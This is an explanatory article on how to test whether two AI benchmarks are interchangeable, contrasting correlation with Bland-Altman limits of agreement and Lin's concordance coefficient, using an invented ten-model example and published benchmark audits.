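# Testing whether two AI benchmarks are interchangeable: Bland-Altman limits, Lin's concordance coefficient and ICC(2,1)

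## Why high correlation does not make two benchmarks interchangeable

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the tasks and report a score, usually the percentage of correct answers. Many benchmarks are meant to measure the same ability, such as mathematics, programming or medical judgement, so people eventually want to replace one with another. They may want a short test instead of a slow and costly one, or fresh questions instead of ones that models may have seen in training. Whether the replacement is safe is a measurement question, which medicine faced decades earlier when hospitals considered replacing one instrument with a cheaper one.

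Bland-Altman limits of agreement give a range that should hold about 95% of the differences between two benchmarks' scores. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) summarizes in one number how close the paired scores are to being equal. The intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) measures agreement between single scores by splitting their variance into its sources. The more familiar ordinary correlation coefficient measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, which need not be the line where they are equal.

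### Same order, convertible scores, same numbers

A developer who says that a new benchmark "agrees" with an old one may mean only that both rank models in the same order. The developer could instead mean that a formula or table can convert new scores into old ones, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius, or that the scores themselves nearly match, so that a model with 70 on the old test gets very close to 70 on the new one.

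Correlation measures association, the tendency of two sets of scores to rise and fall together, whatever their levels. It is relevant to whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order and, up to a point, to whether scores on one can be converted into scores on the other. Using one benchmark's scores in place of the other's requires absolute agreement, which means that the scores themselves are close. For this purpose, two benchmarks are interchangeable when replacing one score with the other changes no score by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, set at the largest difference that would not matter for the decision at hand.

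Testing agencies have long had to distinguish correlated tests from interchangeable ones. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reserves interchangeability for alternate forms of the same test, after a conversion that lets scores on one form replace scores on the other for any purpose. Between different tests he expects only comparable scales, whose alignment depends on the group of people who supplied the data. Dorans, in *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments*, gives the ACT and the SAT as the example. Many American colleges accept either test, and a published table links their scores, but nobody claims that the two can replace each other for every purpose. The College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* describes a converted score as one with the same rank within a group of students, and warns that it does not perfectly predict how a student would do on the other test.

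Scores can sometimes be interchangeable without conversion. For the Army Alpha, an intelligence test from the First World War, developers randomly assigned items to alternate forms and then checked each form's difficulty. According to Moses, they treated raw scores on the forms they kept as interchangeable. Two benchmarks from different teams rarely have such a common origin.

Two benchmarks scored from 0 to 100 do not necessarily agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, scored the decisions of 30 language models at successive stages of cancer care. Average scores ranged from 56.8 to 94.7 for diagnosis, but only from 8.9 to 56.0 for staging, which means working out how far a tumour has spread. A score of 56 would therefore fall just below the worst model at diagnosis and match the best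 one at staging. Nobody proposed the two as substitutes, but a careless reader could easily compare them directly because both look like marks out of 100.

### The ten-model example

Suppose a laboratory runs ten models on two benchmarks, A and B, both scored in percent correct. The models and their scores are invented.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | A minus B | Passes at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
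| 1 | 40 | 36 | 4 | neither |
| 2 | 45 | 37 | 8 | neither |
| 3 | 50 | 45 | 5 | neither |
| 4 | 55 | 48 | 7 | neither |
| 5 | 60 | 54 | 6 | A only |
| 6 | 65 | 62 | 3 | both |
| 7 | 70 | 61 | 9 | both |
| 8 | 75 | 69 | 6 | both |
| 9 | 80 | 76 | 4 | both |
| 10 | 85 | 77 | 8 | both |
| Mean | 62.5 | 56.5 | 6 | |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points of a scatter plot follow a straight line. Write a and b for a model's two scores, and ā and b̄ for the two means. Then

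r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1. In the ten-model example, the numerator is 2022.5 and the two sums under the square root are 2062.5 and 2018.5, so r = 0.991.

Spearman's rho is the same formula applied to ranks instead of scores. Only Models 6 and 7 change places between A and B, so rho = 0.988. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a correction). Ten models make 45 pairs, of which 44 are in the same order and one is not, so tau = (44 − 1)/45 = 0.956.

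*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares language models that scored the same texts for qualities such as sentiment and integrity, reports both r and rho because r measures linear association and rho compares rankings. The two coefficients were broadly similar in that comparison. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) agree that r, rho and tau measure different things on continuous scores, but they point out that all three are equal on yes-or-no data. In the ten-model example, when every score is reduced to pass or fail at 60, r, rho and tau (corrected for ties) all equal 0.82, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence.

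None of the three coefficients measures equality. Adding a constant to every B score raises the mean of B by the same constant, so each deviation b − b̄ stays the same, and so does r. Multiplying every B score by a positive number k makes each deviation k times as large, which multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of r by k, so k cancels. If every B score in the table were 30 points lower, r would still be 0.991, but no model would pass at 60. Rho and tau stay the same under an even wider range of changes, since any change that keeps the scores in the same order leaves them unaffected.

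Two benchmarks are interchangeable only if their scores lie close to the line of equality, where B = A. On a plot of B against A, all ten models fall below that line, scoring 3 to 9 points lower on B than on A. The correlation is still high (r = 0.991) because the scores lie close to a different straight line, about 6 points lower. With a pass mark of 60, six models pass on A but only five pass on B, because Model 5 passes on A and fails on B.

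Converting B scores to A's scale looks much more promising. Adding 6 to every B score brings each within 3 points of the matching A score, and the same six models pass. But the 6 comes from these models, and a different set might need a different correction.

### Bland and Altman's case against correlation

The classic argument against using correlation to measure agreement is in Bland and Altman's (1986) *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They noted that many studies offered the correlation coefficient, r, as an indicator of agreement, and wrote, "It is no such thing." Their main example compared two peak flow meters, which measure how fast a person can breathe out. Seventeen of Bland's colleagues and relatives blew into a large standard meter and a miniature one, and the correlation between the two sets of readings was 0.94. Bland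 and Altman gave five reasons not to treat this figure as evidence that the meters agreed.

They first argue that perfect correlation requires only that the points lie on some straight line, while perfect agreement requires that line to be the line of equality.

Correlation is also unaffected by differences in scale. Skinfold calipers measure a double layer of fat, so halving a reading gives the thickness of one layer. The original and halved readings have a correlation of exactly 1, but they can't be mixed in one table because one set is twice the other. A scoring convention alone can create the same problem for benchmarks. If B gave half the credit that A gives for the same work, the difference would not affect r.

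The argument about range is less obvious, and for benchmarks I would guess it does the most damage in practice.

The wider the spread of true values in the sample, the higher the correlation, even if the instruments are no better. Among people who blew less than 500 litres a minute, r was 0.88, and among the rest it was 0.90, both lower than the 0.94 for everyone together. These lower values do not mean that the meters agreed less well within each half. The correlation also falls within subsets of the ten-model example. It is 0.980 for Models 1 to 5, 0.947 for Models 6 to 10, and 0.80 for Models 5 to 7, yet the average gap is 6 points in all three groups. A developer who tests models ranging from tiny to very large will almost certainly get a high r, but a buyer choosing among three models with similar scores will learn little from it.

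*Agreed Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2012) recalls an extreme case from a study of knee and leg circumference. Even the least reliable measurement had a correlation of 0.99 between two observers, because the correlation mostly reflected how much leg size varies between people.

A significance test of r checks whether the data are compatible with no linear relation. Two methods designed to measure the same quantity are almost certain to be related, so a significant r does not show that they agree. With ten models, any r above about 0.63 is significant at the usual 5% level. The r of 0.991 gives a p-value below one in ten million, and the p-value would be the same if every score on B were 30 points lower.

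The test can also mislead in the other direction, by finding no significant correlation between methods that agree. One of the papers that prompted Bland and Altman's work compared two ways of measuring stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps in a beat. It took repeated pairs of readings on each of 20 patients, found a significant correlation in only one patient, and concluded that the methods did not agree. But if a patient's stroke volume is constant, the readings vary only through measurement error, and there is no reason to expect the errors of two separate methods to correlate. At the 5% level, chance alone would be expected to produce one significant result in 20, however good or bad the agreement. Someone who ran a single model many times on two benchmarks and correlated the results could make the same mistake.

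The last of the five arguments is that poor agreement and high correlation occur together in real data. Two methods of estimating the gestational age of babies had r = 0.85, but babies at 35 weeks by one method ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. In an earlier comparison of the two kinds of peak flow meter, the correlation was 0.992. The investigators then connected the meters in series, so that both measured the same breath, and r rose to 0.996, which they considered a material improvement. If a correlation of 0.992 can be materially improved, the usual standard for a high correlation is far too low.

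In the 17 volunteers, the two meters differed by only 2.1 litres a minute on average. For an individual, however, the mini meter could read about 80 litres a minute below the large one or 76 above it, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable for clinical use. They collected the data to demonstrate a method and said that the figures were not evidence about the instruments in general. The disagreement between the meters is scatter, which correcting the average would not reduce, whereas most of the disagreement in the ten-model example is a steady shift that a correction could remove.

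High correlation is not sufficient for agreement, since two graders can correlate perfectly and still differ by a constant. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) makes this point but also calls strong association necessary for agreement, which is true only when the things being scored differ enough from one another. If every model in a comparison sits within a point or two of the rest, two benchmarks can give each model nearly the same score and still show an r near zero, because noise makes up most of the remaining variation.

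### High correlation, poor agreement: graders of farming advice

The gap between correlation and agreement can be much wider than in the invented example. In one study, a language model wrote advice for rice growers from data on 28 fields in Japan, then revised it ten times. Twelve crop scientists and a panel of 14 language-model judges scored all eleven versions on seven criteria, including clarity and practicality, using a 7-point scale.

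Across the seven criteria and their average, the correlation (r) between the panel's mean scores and the scientists' ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. Lin's concordance coefficient (CCC), which equals 1 only if every pair of scores is equal, ranged from 0.04 to 0.38. On scientific credibility, r was 0.94 and the CCC was 0.28; on clarity, they were 0.74 and 0.04. The panel scored higher than the scientists on every criterion, by 1.42 to 2.27 points, or a fifth to a third of the scale. A reader who saw only the correlations might have let the panel replace the scientists, which would have raised the scores on each criterion by that much.

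Subtracting a constant would not have fixed this, because the gap between the two groups varied. The scientists gave the original version an average of 3.68 and the panel gave it 4.78, a gap of 1.1 points. For the final version, after ten rounds of revision, the averages were 2.64 and 5.18, a gap of more than 2.5. The scientists thought the advice had become worse and the panel thought it had improved, so the groups did not fully agree even on the order of the versions. Rho between the two groups ranged from 0.58 to 0.90, but with only eleven versions the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for clarity runs from −0.28 to 0.79.

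### When order alone is enough

The panel was still useful for deciding when to stop revising, because that requires knowing only which version is best, and a constant excess in the panel's scores does not change which version that is. On the overall average, the scientists' scores peaked after the third revision and the panel's after the fourth. In all eight series of scores, the two peaks were within one round of each other. Individual judges were less reliable. The best judge's peak was within one round of the scientists' in seven of the eight series, while the worst judge, the same model that had written the advice, managed this in only one.

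Order is enough when the decision depends only on who is ahead and every candidate has a score from the same test. *ADAPTS* (2026), which evaluates a language-model system for rating the severity of patients' symptoms, similarly notes that a high correlation suggests the system can put the most severe cases first even if its point values are slightly shifted. Models 8, 9 and 10 are the top three on both A and B, so a laboratory that wants three finalists can run whichever benchmark is cheaper. It cannot do so to choose between Models 6 and 7, because their order differs between the two benchmarks. A rho of 0.988 does not show where in the ranking that swap occurs.

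Agreement on order is not enough when the size of a score matters, as it does for a pass mark or for measuring improvement. If one benchmark compresses scores, a ten-point gain on the other might show up as five, even with r at 1. A ranking that combines scores from two benchmarks also needs those scores to agree in level, or a sound conversion between them. For example, if Model 7 has been run only on A, where it scored 70, and Model 8 only on B, where it scored 69, a combined list puts Model 7 ahead. Yet when both models are run on both benchmarks, Model 8 leads by 5 points on A and by 8 on B.

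## Preparing the comparison: models, scoring rules, units and tolerance

Before comparing two benchmarks, an analyst must decide how large a difference would matter, which models to run, how to score their answers and what unit to use. Any of these choices can change the conclusion. An analyst who makes them after seeing the scores may unintentionally pick the ones that make the benchmarks agree.

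### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance depends on the decision the score is used to make. Suppose the laboratory in the ten-model example wants a model to answer customers' questions, and releases one only if it scores at least 60 on A. Suppose also that, in earlier releases, models scoring between 55 and 60 made a little extra work for its staff, while models below 55 drove customers away. The laboratory can therefore accept an error of at most 5 points at the pass mark, so it sets the tolerance at 5.

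That reasoning covers only the mistake of releasing a model that B scores too high. B can also score a good model too low, leading the laboratory to hold it back, as happens with Model 5. If a delay does less harm than losing a customer, the laboratory can allow a larger error in that direction or, for simplicity, apply the stricter figure to both. In a test of a dangerous ability, such as writing malware, a high score would block the release, so scoring a model too low would be the more harmful error.

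For a published ranking, the tolerance depends on the gaps between models. If changing benchmarks can move each score by up to t points either way, the gap between two models can change by up to 2t, so their order is certain to hold only if the gap is larger than 2t. Neighbouring models in the example are 5 points apart on A, so the tolerance must be below 2.5 points. An equal drop in every score does not change the ranking if all the models switch to B together, so the tolerance applies to the differences that remain after adding the average gap of 6 points to every B score. Model 6 is then 3 points higher on B than on A and Model 7 is 3 points lower, so they change places.

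Scores in real rankings can be much closer together. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, gives three models scores of 89.7, 89.1 and 87.7 on SecBench. Protecting that order would require a tolerance below 0.3 points, which is unrealistic because the 95% interval for the first model alone runs from 87.4 to 92.0. A publisher would do better to choose the smallest gap worth reporting and set the tolerance at half of it. For example, if models within 4 points of each other share a place, the tolerance is 2 points.

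*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) takes a related approach to shortened versions of large benchmarks. It measures how far apart two models must be for the short version to put them in the same order as the full one at a chosen rate. The required gap grows as that rate rises from 0.7 to 0.95, so a publisher also has to choose how often a wrong order is acceptable.

Medical researchers broadly agree that the tolerance should be set before the data are collected. Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, found wide support for this rule among seven proposals for reporting such studies. But in Gerke's own worked example, which compared two readings of the size of a heart chamber in 140 people, nobody had set acceptable limits beforehand. Gerke had to judge afterwards whether differences of up to about 2.4 square centimetres were small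 for a chamber averaging 24.1 square centimetres.

A hospital laboratory had the same difficulty when it compared two instruments for detecting viral infections. *Acceptability Limits for Inter-instrument Variability in Viral Serological Tests* states that acceptable limits must be set first, based on clinical or other needs. The laboratory found no industry standard, so it estimated a 5% limit from its own measurements and acknowledged that the figure needed checking elsewhere. A limit estimated this way describes how much two instruments usually differ, but can't show that the difference is harmless.

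### Choosing the models

Developers usually check a new benchmark by correlating its results with those of an established one. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) analysed over 40 benchmarks to study how much the measured agreement depends on choices that developers seldom justify. They also released BenchBench, a software package for making such comparisons, and presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025 as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*.

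One of their comparisons paired Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two answers, with MT-Bench, in which a language model marks answers to a fixed set of questions. Kendall's tau between the two ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included, so a developer could have reported either figure in good faith. With ten models, a tau of 0.65 means that the benchmarks order about eight of the 45 pairs differently, while 0.99 means they order almost none differently.

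Small samples cause part of this instability. The standard deviation of tau across small random sets of models approached 0.25. When Perlitz and colleagues chose models that were adjacent in the ranking instead of choosing at random, agreement fell, especially in the smallest sets. A narrow range of models also lowers coefficients of agreement, even if the two benchmarks' scores are just as close. They advise using at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range of sizes, designs and training methods, and reporting results for groups of neighbouring models as well as for the whole set. Selecting models this way cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.20, and adding their other recommendations reduced it to 0.10.

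Their advice concerns only association, and some of it does not carry over to absolute agreement. They recommend comparing a new benchmark with an average of several old ones, computed from how often each model beats the others. This makes the ranking more stable, but a win rate is not a percentage of correct answers, so its difference from a benchmark score cannot be checked against a tolerance in percentage points. They also count a benchmark as agreeing if its correlation with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks, so a benchmark that agrees poorly can pass if the others do too.

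Ten models is also a small sample. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which followed the BenchBench advice, used 15 models and put the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. That is precise enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. The same approximation, 1/√(n − 1), gives 0.33 for ten models.

For absolute agreement, an analyst can plan the number of models from the precision of the two limits of agreement. Bland's note *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement* gives the standard error of each limit as roughly

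√(3s²/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of models. In the ten-model example s is 2, so the standard error is 1.1 and a 95% interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of each limit. Against a tolerance of 5 that is a lot. Pinning each limit down to within a point would take 47 models. Medical rules of thumb ask for more still: Gerke cites one of at least 100 subjects and another of 50 subjects with three measurements by each method.

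Published scores will rarely supply that many. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses test data from *BenchPress*, which compiles the scores of 83 models on 49 benchmarks from papers and developers' own documents. Only 33.8% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. Two benchmarks would have nine or ten models in common on average if the gaps were random, but they are not, because developers choose which results to publish and may leave out the poor ones. An analyst who can afford it should run both benchmarks on a fresh set of models.

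The set should also resemble the models that B will score in future. A random sample of all available models suits a public leaderboard, but a laboratory that plans to use B only on its strongest new models needs a sample made up mostly of high-scoring ones.

### Related models

Ten models from two developers contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Models built from the same base share training data and habits of answering, so if one of them does unusually well on B, its relatives probably do too. Suppose that the n models come in families of m, and that ρ is the correlation between the A minus B differences of two models in the same family. For estimating the bias, which is the mean difference between the benchmarks, they are worth about

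n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

unrelated models. With two families of five and ρ = 0.5, ten models are worth 10/3, or between three and four.

An analyst can keep all the related models and widen the interval to allow for them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 53 models from 31 families. It used a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole families at random, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic for their models. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which families were sampled.

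The alternative is to drop near-duplicate models before the comparison. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) recorded which questions each model answered correctly and selected 114 models so that no two records correlated at 0.8 or more. This catches similarities that family names don't show, such as those between two companies' models trained on the same data. It may also remove unrelated models that happen to miss the same questions. The cluster bootstrap seems safer when there are many families, but with only two or three it has too few to resample.

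### Matching the scoring pipelines

A benchmark score depends on how the test is run and marked, as well as on the model and the questions. Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark as a pipeline made up of a dataset, a prompt, the model's settings, a rule for finding and marking the answer, and a rule for combining the marks. They used ten models to check each stage of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 48,662 questions in 23 tasks.

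Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, contain tasks that look almost the same. Both ask a model to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and to name the group behind an attack. Yet the two benchmarks were barely interchangeable even for ranking models. Kendall's tau-b, which corrects for ties, was only 0.29 for the severity tasks and 0.24 for naming attackers. Leaving ties aside, about 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

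Berriche and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to scoring conventions. On the attacker task, CTI-Bench has a lenient rule that also gives credit for naming a related group, while AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 86% under the lenient rule and 33% on AthenaBench. The lenient rule explains only part of this gap, since GPT-5.4 still scored 74% under CTI-Bench's strict rule. The auditors also ran both tasks through one common pipeline, which removed pipeline differences as an explanation, and the scores were 70% and 30%. Most of the remaining 40 points presumably come from the questions, of which there were only 50 in one task and 100 in the other.

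Output limits and scoring rules within single benchmarks sometimes changed a model's score by more than 80 points. RedSage-Bench stops a model at its first line break, and Qwen3.6 reached one while still reasoning, before answering. Removing that rule and leaving enough room for the reasoning to finish raised its score by 85.9 points. SecEval allowed five tokens (pieces of text) per answer, below the minimum accepted by the service hosting GPT-5.4, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. With 16 tokens it scored 81.4%. On one CTI-Bench task, the official script left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%. Its score over all the questions was 0.2%.

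A careful analyst would notice a score of 0.3% for a strong model, but smaller effects are easier to miss. Among the models affected, switching between picking the most probable option and reading a written answer changed scores by a median of 2.8 points, more than half of the laboratory's tolerance of 5. When Berriche and colleagues compared each benchmark's original ranking with the one from their common pipeline, Spearman's rho was between −0.47 and 0.73. Even a benchmark at the top of that range is unlikely to agree with a different benchmark.

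Before comparing A and B, the laboratory should use the same version of each model on both, with the same reasoning settings and an output limit long enough to finish an answer. It should count unreadable answers in the same way, usually as wrong, and give partial credit on both benchmarks or on neither. Reading a few dozen raw answers from each model will reveal most of the gross failures. If the laboratory plans to take B's scores from a public leaderboard, however, it should instead compare A with B as the leaderboard runs it, including any faults in its setup.

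A shared question format can also make two benchmarks look more interchangeable than they are. Across pairs of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format, such as multiple choice or marking by a language model, predicted rank agreement more strongly than a shared subject did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The formats were not randomly assigned, so these figures do not prove that format causes the agreement. Still, two multiple-choice tests may rank models alike partly because some models are better at multiple choice.

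### Putting scores in one unit

The two severity tasks show how much a unit can hide. CTI-Bench reports a model's average error on a standard severity scale, so lower is better. AthenaBench turns the same average error into a score out of 100, where higher is better:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − error/7.7)

Under the common pipeline, GPT-5.4 had an average error of 1.02 on CTI-Bench, which this formula converts to a score of 86.8. Its AthenaBench score was 85.7. The corresponding scores are 89.5 and 88.7 for Sonnet 4.6, and 87.9 and 87.8 for Gemma-4. Three models are too few to draw a conclusion, but in a common unit each model's two scores are within about a point of each other, even though the two tasks' overall rankings agreed poorly.

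Percentages need adjusting too when guessing pays better on one benchmark than on the other. A model that guesses at random gets 50% on true-or-false questions and 20% on questions with five options. Suppose that a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, and that a guess succeeds with probability g. Its expected share of correct answers is p = K + (1 − K)g, and solving for K gives the chance-corrected score:

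K = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Correction for guessing turns a raw score of 60% into 20% on the true-or-false test and 50% on the one with five options. In the audit, GPT-5.4 scored 88.4% on a true-or-false task about vulnerability records and 91.0% on a five-option knowledge test. Correction lowers these scores to 76.8% and 88.8%, which widens the gap from 2.6 points to 12.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model picks at random among all the options whenever it can't identify the right answer, but models often rule out some options first. Corrected scores are therefore only on an approximate common scale, and they don't measure knowledge. The correction also enlarges differences between scores. On a true-or-false test, a difference of 5 raw points becomes 10 corrected points, so the analyst must convert the tolerance as well. Scores below chance become negative and should stay negative,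 because raising them to zero would change the differences being measured.

This correction is legitimate because g comes from the design of the test, so an analyst can work it out before running any models. Standardizing the scores, by contrast, takes its adjustment from the results being compared. The usual method subtracts each benchmark's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This removes any difference in mean or spread between the benchmarks, which is most of what a test of absolute agreement is meant to detect.

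The effect on the CCC is easy to derive. Let s_a² and s_b² be the variances of the two sets of scores, and let s_ab be their covariance, which measures how far they vary together. Then

CCC = 2s_ab / [s_a² + s_b² + (ā − b̄)²]

A difference between the means, or between the variances, makes the denominator larger relative to the numerator and lowers the CCC. Now give both benchmarks the same mean and the same variance s². The last term disappears and the covariance becomes rs², so

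CCC = 2rs² / (s² + s²) = r

In the ten-model example, the CCC of the raw scores is 0.911, and standardizing the scores raises it to 0.991, the value of r. If every B score were 30 points lower, the raw CCC would fall to 0.24, but the standardized CCC would still be 0.991. An analyst who standardized the scores would then report near-perfect agreement between two benchmarks whose scores are 36 points apart on average.

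Rescaling each benchmark so that its worst model gets 0 and its best gets 100 has a similar fault. Models 1 and 10 are worst and best on both A and B, so each would get the same rescaled score on both benchmarks, whatever the benchmarks measured. Both kinds of rescaling also depend on which other models are in the sample, so adding one very weak model would change most of the other models' rescaled scores. An analyst may still want to estimate a conversion from B to A, but has to test it on models that weren't used to estimate it.

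### Fine-tuning before testing

Models are also unequally prepared for a benchmark, because some have seen far more similar material in training than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to even this out by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained a separate copy of each of 61 models on practice material and then tested it. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

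Among models not previously trained to follow instructions, skill at predicting ordinary text before the fine-tuning already matched the later benchmark rankings fairly well, with an average tau of 0.78. This is evidence against the objection that the extra training simply made the models more alike. For models that had been trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) brought the rankings from two mathematics benchmarks closer together without using any practice material, which also suggests that uneven preparation is a source of disagreement.

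The result can't justify replacing A with B, because tau measures only association. More importantly, fine-tuning changes the models. Testing them after fine-tuning shows which would do best given the same preparation. This helps someone choosing a model to adapt, which is why the method's authors recommend it alongside ordinary testing. But the laboratory in the example has to decide whether to release Model 5 as it is, and its customers wouldn't get a version with extra training on each benchmark.

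## Bland-Altman limits of agreement: how far apart two scores can be

Once two benchmarks report scores in the same unit, an analyst can subtract one score from the other for each model. Bland and Altman's limits of agreement mark the range where about 95% of those differences should fall. The range is in the same unit as the scores, so the analyst can compare it directly with the tolerance.

### From differences to limits

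Write d for a model's A score minus its B score, d̄ for the mean of the differences (the bias) and n for the number of models. The standard deviation of the differences is

s = √[Σ(d − d̄)² / (n − 1)]

and the limits of agreement are d̄ − 1.96s and d̄ + 1.96s. The 1986 paper rounds 1.96 to 2.

In the ten-model example, the differences are 4, 8, 5, 7, 6, 3, 9, 6, 4 and 8, so the bias is 6. Their squared distances from 6 add up to 36. Dividing by 9 gives 4, so s is 2, and the limits are

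6 − 1.96 × 2 = 2.08 and 6 + 1.96 × 2 = 9.92

A laboratory that replaces A with B should therefore expect a model's score to drop by 2 to 10 points. It tolerates a difference of at most 5 points, but the two scores differ by more than that for six of the ten models.

These limits make sense only if the differences have much the same average and spread at every level of score. The analyst checks this on a difference plot, often called a Bland-Altman plot. Each model is a point, with the average of its two scores on the horizontal axis and the difference on the vertical axis. Model 1, which scored 40 and 36, sits at 38 across and 4 up. Horizontal lines mark the bias and the two limits. Chatfield, Cole and colleagues (2024) point out in *blandaltman* that this is a scatter plot of one score against the other, turned 45 degrees clockwise and rescaled, so the line of equality becomes the horizontal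 line at zero.

The University of York's *Assessing Agreement Between Methods Of Clinical Measurement*, a set of teaching notes based on the 1986 paper, recommends using the same scale on both axes because a stretched vertical axis can make small differences look alarming. According to the notes, some of the original figures broke this rule.

All ten models in the example lie between the limits, and the differences are almost uncorrelated with the averages (correlation 0.08). In *Applying the Right Statistics*, Bland and Altman (2003) complained that many researchers treat the plot as the whole analysis. The plot only checks the assumptions, so a paper that prints one without stating the limits has left out the result.

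### How precise the limits are

Another ten models would give different limits. The standard error of the bias is s/√n, or 0.63 in the example. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the estimated bias, where 2.26 is the value from the t distribution with n − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom. The bias could plausibly be anywhere from 4.57 to 7.43.

The limits are less certain than the bias because they depend on s as well as on d̄. The squared standard error of d̄ is s²/n, and that of 1.96s is roughly 1.92s²/n. These add up to nearly 3s²/n, which gives the approximate standard error used earlier to plan the number of models. With a multiplier of 2.26 instead of the 1.96 used there, each limit in the example is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way. The lower limit could be from −0.4 to 4.6, and the upper limit from 7.4 to 12.4, which is well above the tolerance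 of 5 throughout.

The 1986 approximation puts each interval symmetrically around its limit, which is wrong for small samples. With ten models, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 0.69 to 1.83 times s, so the true limits could lie further outside the estimated limits than inside them. Carkeet's *Exact parametric confidence intervals for Bland–Altman limits of agreement* (2015) corrects this with the noncentral t distribution, and Chatfield and colleagues give the resulting multipliers of s. For ten models, the interval for the upper limit runs from d̄ + 1.16s to d̄ + 3.80s, which is 8.3 to 13.6 in the example, and the interval for the lower limit runs from −1.6 to 3.7. With 100 models, the multipliers are 1.66 and 2.34, much closer to 1.96. Since software now computes the exact intervals, there is little reason to use the approximation for a handful of models.

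MedCalc's *Bland-Altman plot*, a manual page for a statistics program, advises calling two methods interchangeable only if the outer ends of both intervals lie within the largest allowed difference. B fails this test because its outer ends are −1.6 and 13.6, and 13.6 is more than the 5 points allowed.

Limits estimated from ten models will, on average, contain only about 91% of new models' differences. A range with a 95% chance of containing the next model's difference needs a multiplier of 2.37 instead of 1.96, and runs from 1.3 to 10.7. For 95% confidence that the range covers at least 95% of all models' differences, the multiplier must be 3.41, which gives −0.8 to 12.8. Statisticians call this last range a tolerance interval, although it is unrelated to the tolerance set in advance. Chatfield and colleagues cite statisticians who would report one of these wider ranges instead of the limits,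 and others who doubt that either wider range is useful. The choice between the limits and the range for the next model can change the conclusion when there are ten models, but it hardly matters with 100.

Related models in the sample would make all these ranges too narrow.

### Why the bias cannot settle the question

The bias is an average over models, but a laboratory uses one model's score at a time. If five models scored 10 points higher on B than on A and five scored 10 points lower, the bias would be zero, yet replacing A with B would change every model's score by 10 points.

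A significance test of the bias can lead someone to accept a method that agrees poorly and reject one that agrees well, as two medical comparisons in the 1986 paper show. For the two peak flow meters, the 95% interval for the bias ran from −22.0 to 17.8 litres a minute. It includes zero, so a test would find no significant bias, even though the meters could differ by 80 litres a minute on one person. For two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood, the bias was 0.42 percentage points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.70, so it was statistically significant. But the limits of agreement were only −2.0 and 2.8, and Bland and Altman were confident that the new method could replace the old one.

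In the ten-model example, the p-value for the bias is about five in a million. It would fall further with more models, as it would for any nonzero bias, however trivial. The limits of agreement instead settle at their values for the whole population of models as the sample grows, and a laboratory can judge whether differences of that size would change its decisions.

### What can go wrong on the plot

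The calculation assumes that the bias and the spread of the differences are the same at every score level, and that the differences, though not necessarily the scores, are roughly normally distributed. Bland and Altman also recommended a histogram of the differences. Few researchers draw one, and with ten models it would show little.

When the differences spread out more at higher scores, the points fan out from left to right. Chatfield and colleagues show this with 206 blood samples, using a new test and a conventional one to measure a protein linked to vitamin A deficiency. One pair of limits for all the samples would run from about −0.50 to 0.29 micromoles per litre, which is too wide at low levels and too narrow at high ones. If the spread grows in proportion to the measurement, the usual remedy is to take logarithms first. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio,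 so the limits convert back into ratios. For about 95% of samples, the new test should read between 0.64 and 1.27 times the conventional one.

Ratios would suit benchmarks that measure cost or time per task. They are less suitable for percentages, because a model can score zero, which has no logarithm, and because percentages have a ceiling. If two scores average m, they can differ by at most 2(100 − m) points near the ceiling and 2m points near zero, so an average of 98 allows a difference of no more than 4. The points on the plot therefore narrow to a wedge at either end. The upper limit of 9.92 in the example would be impossible for any model averaging more than about 95. Small differences for such models are weak evidence that the benchmarks agree, because the ceiling rules out large ones. An analyst can compare error rates instead. Scores of 98 and 96 are only 2 points apart, but the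 error rate doubles from 2% to 4%.

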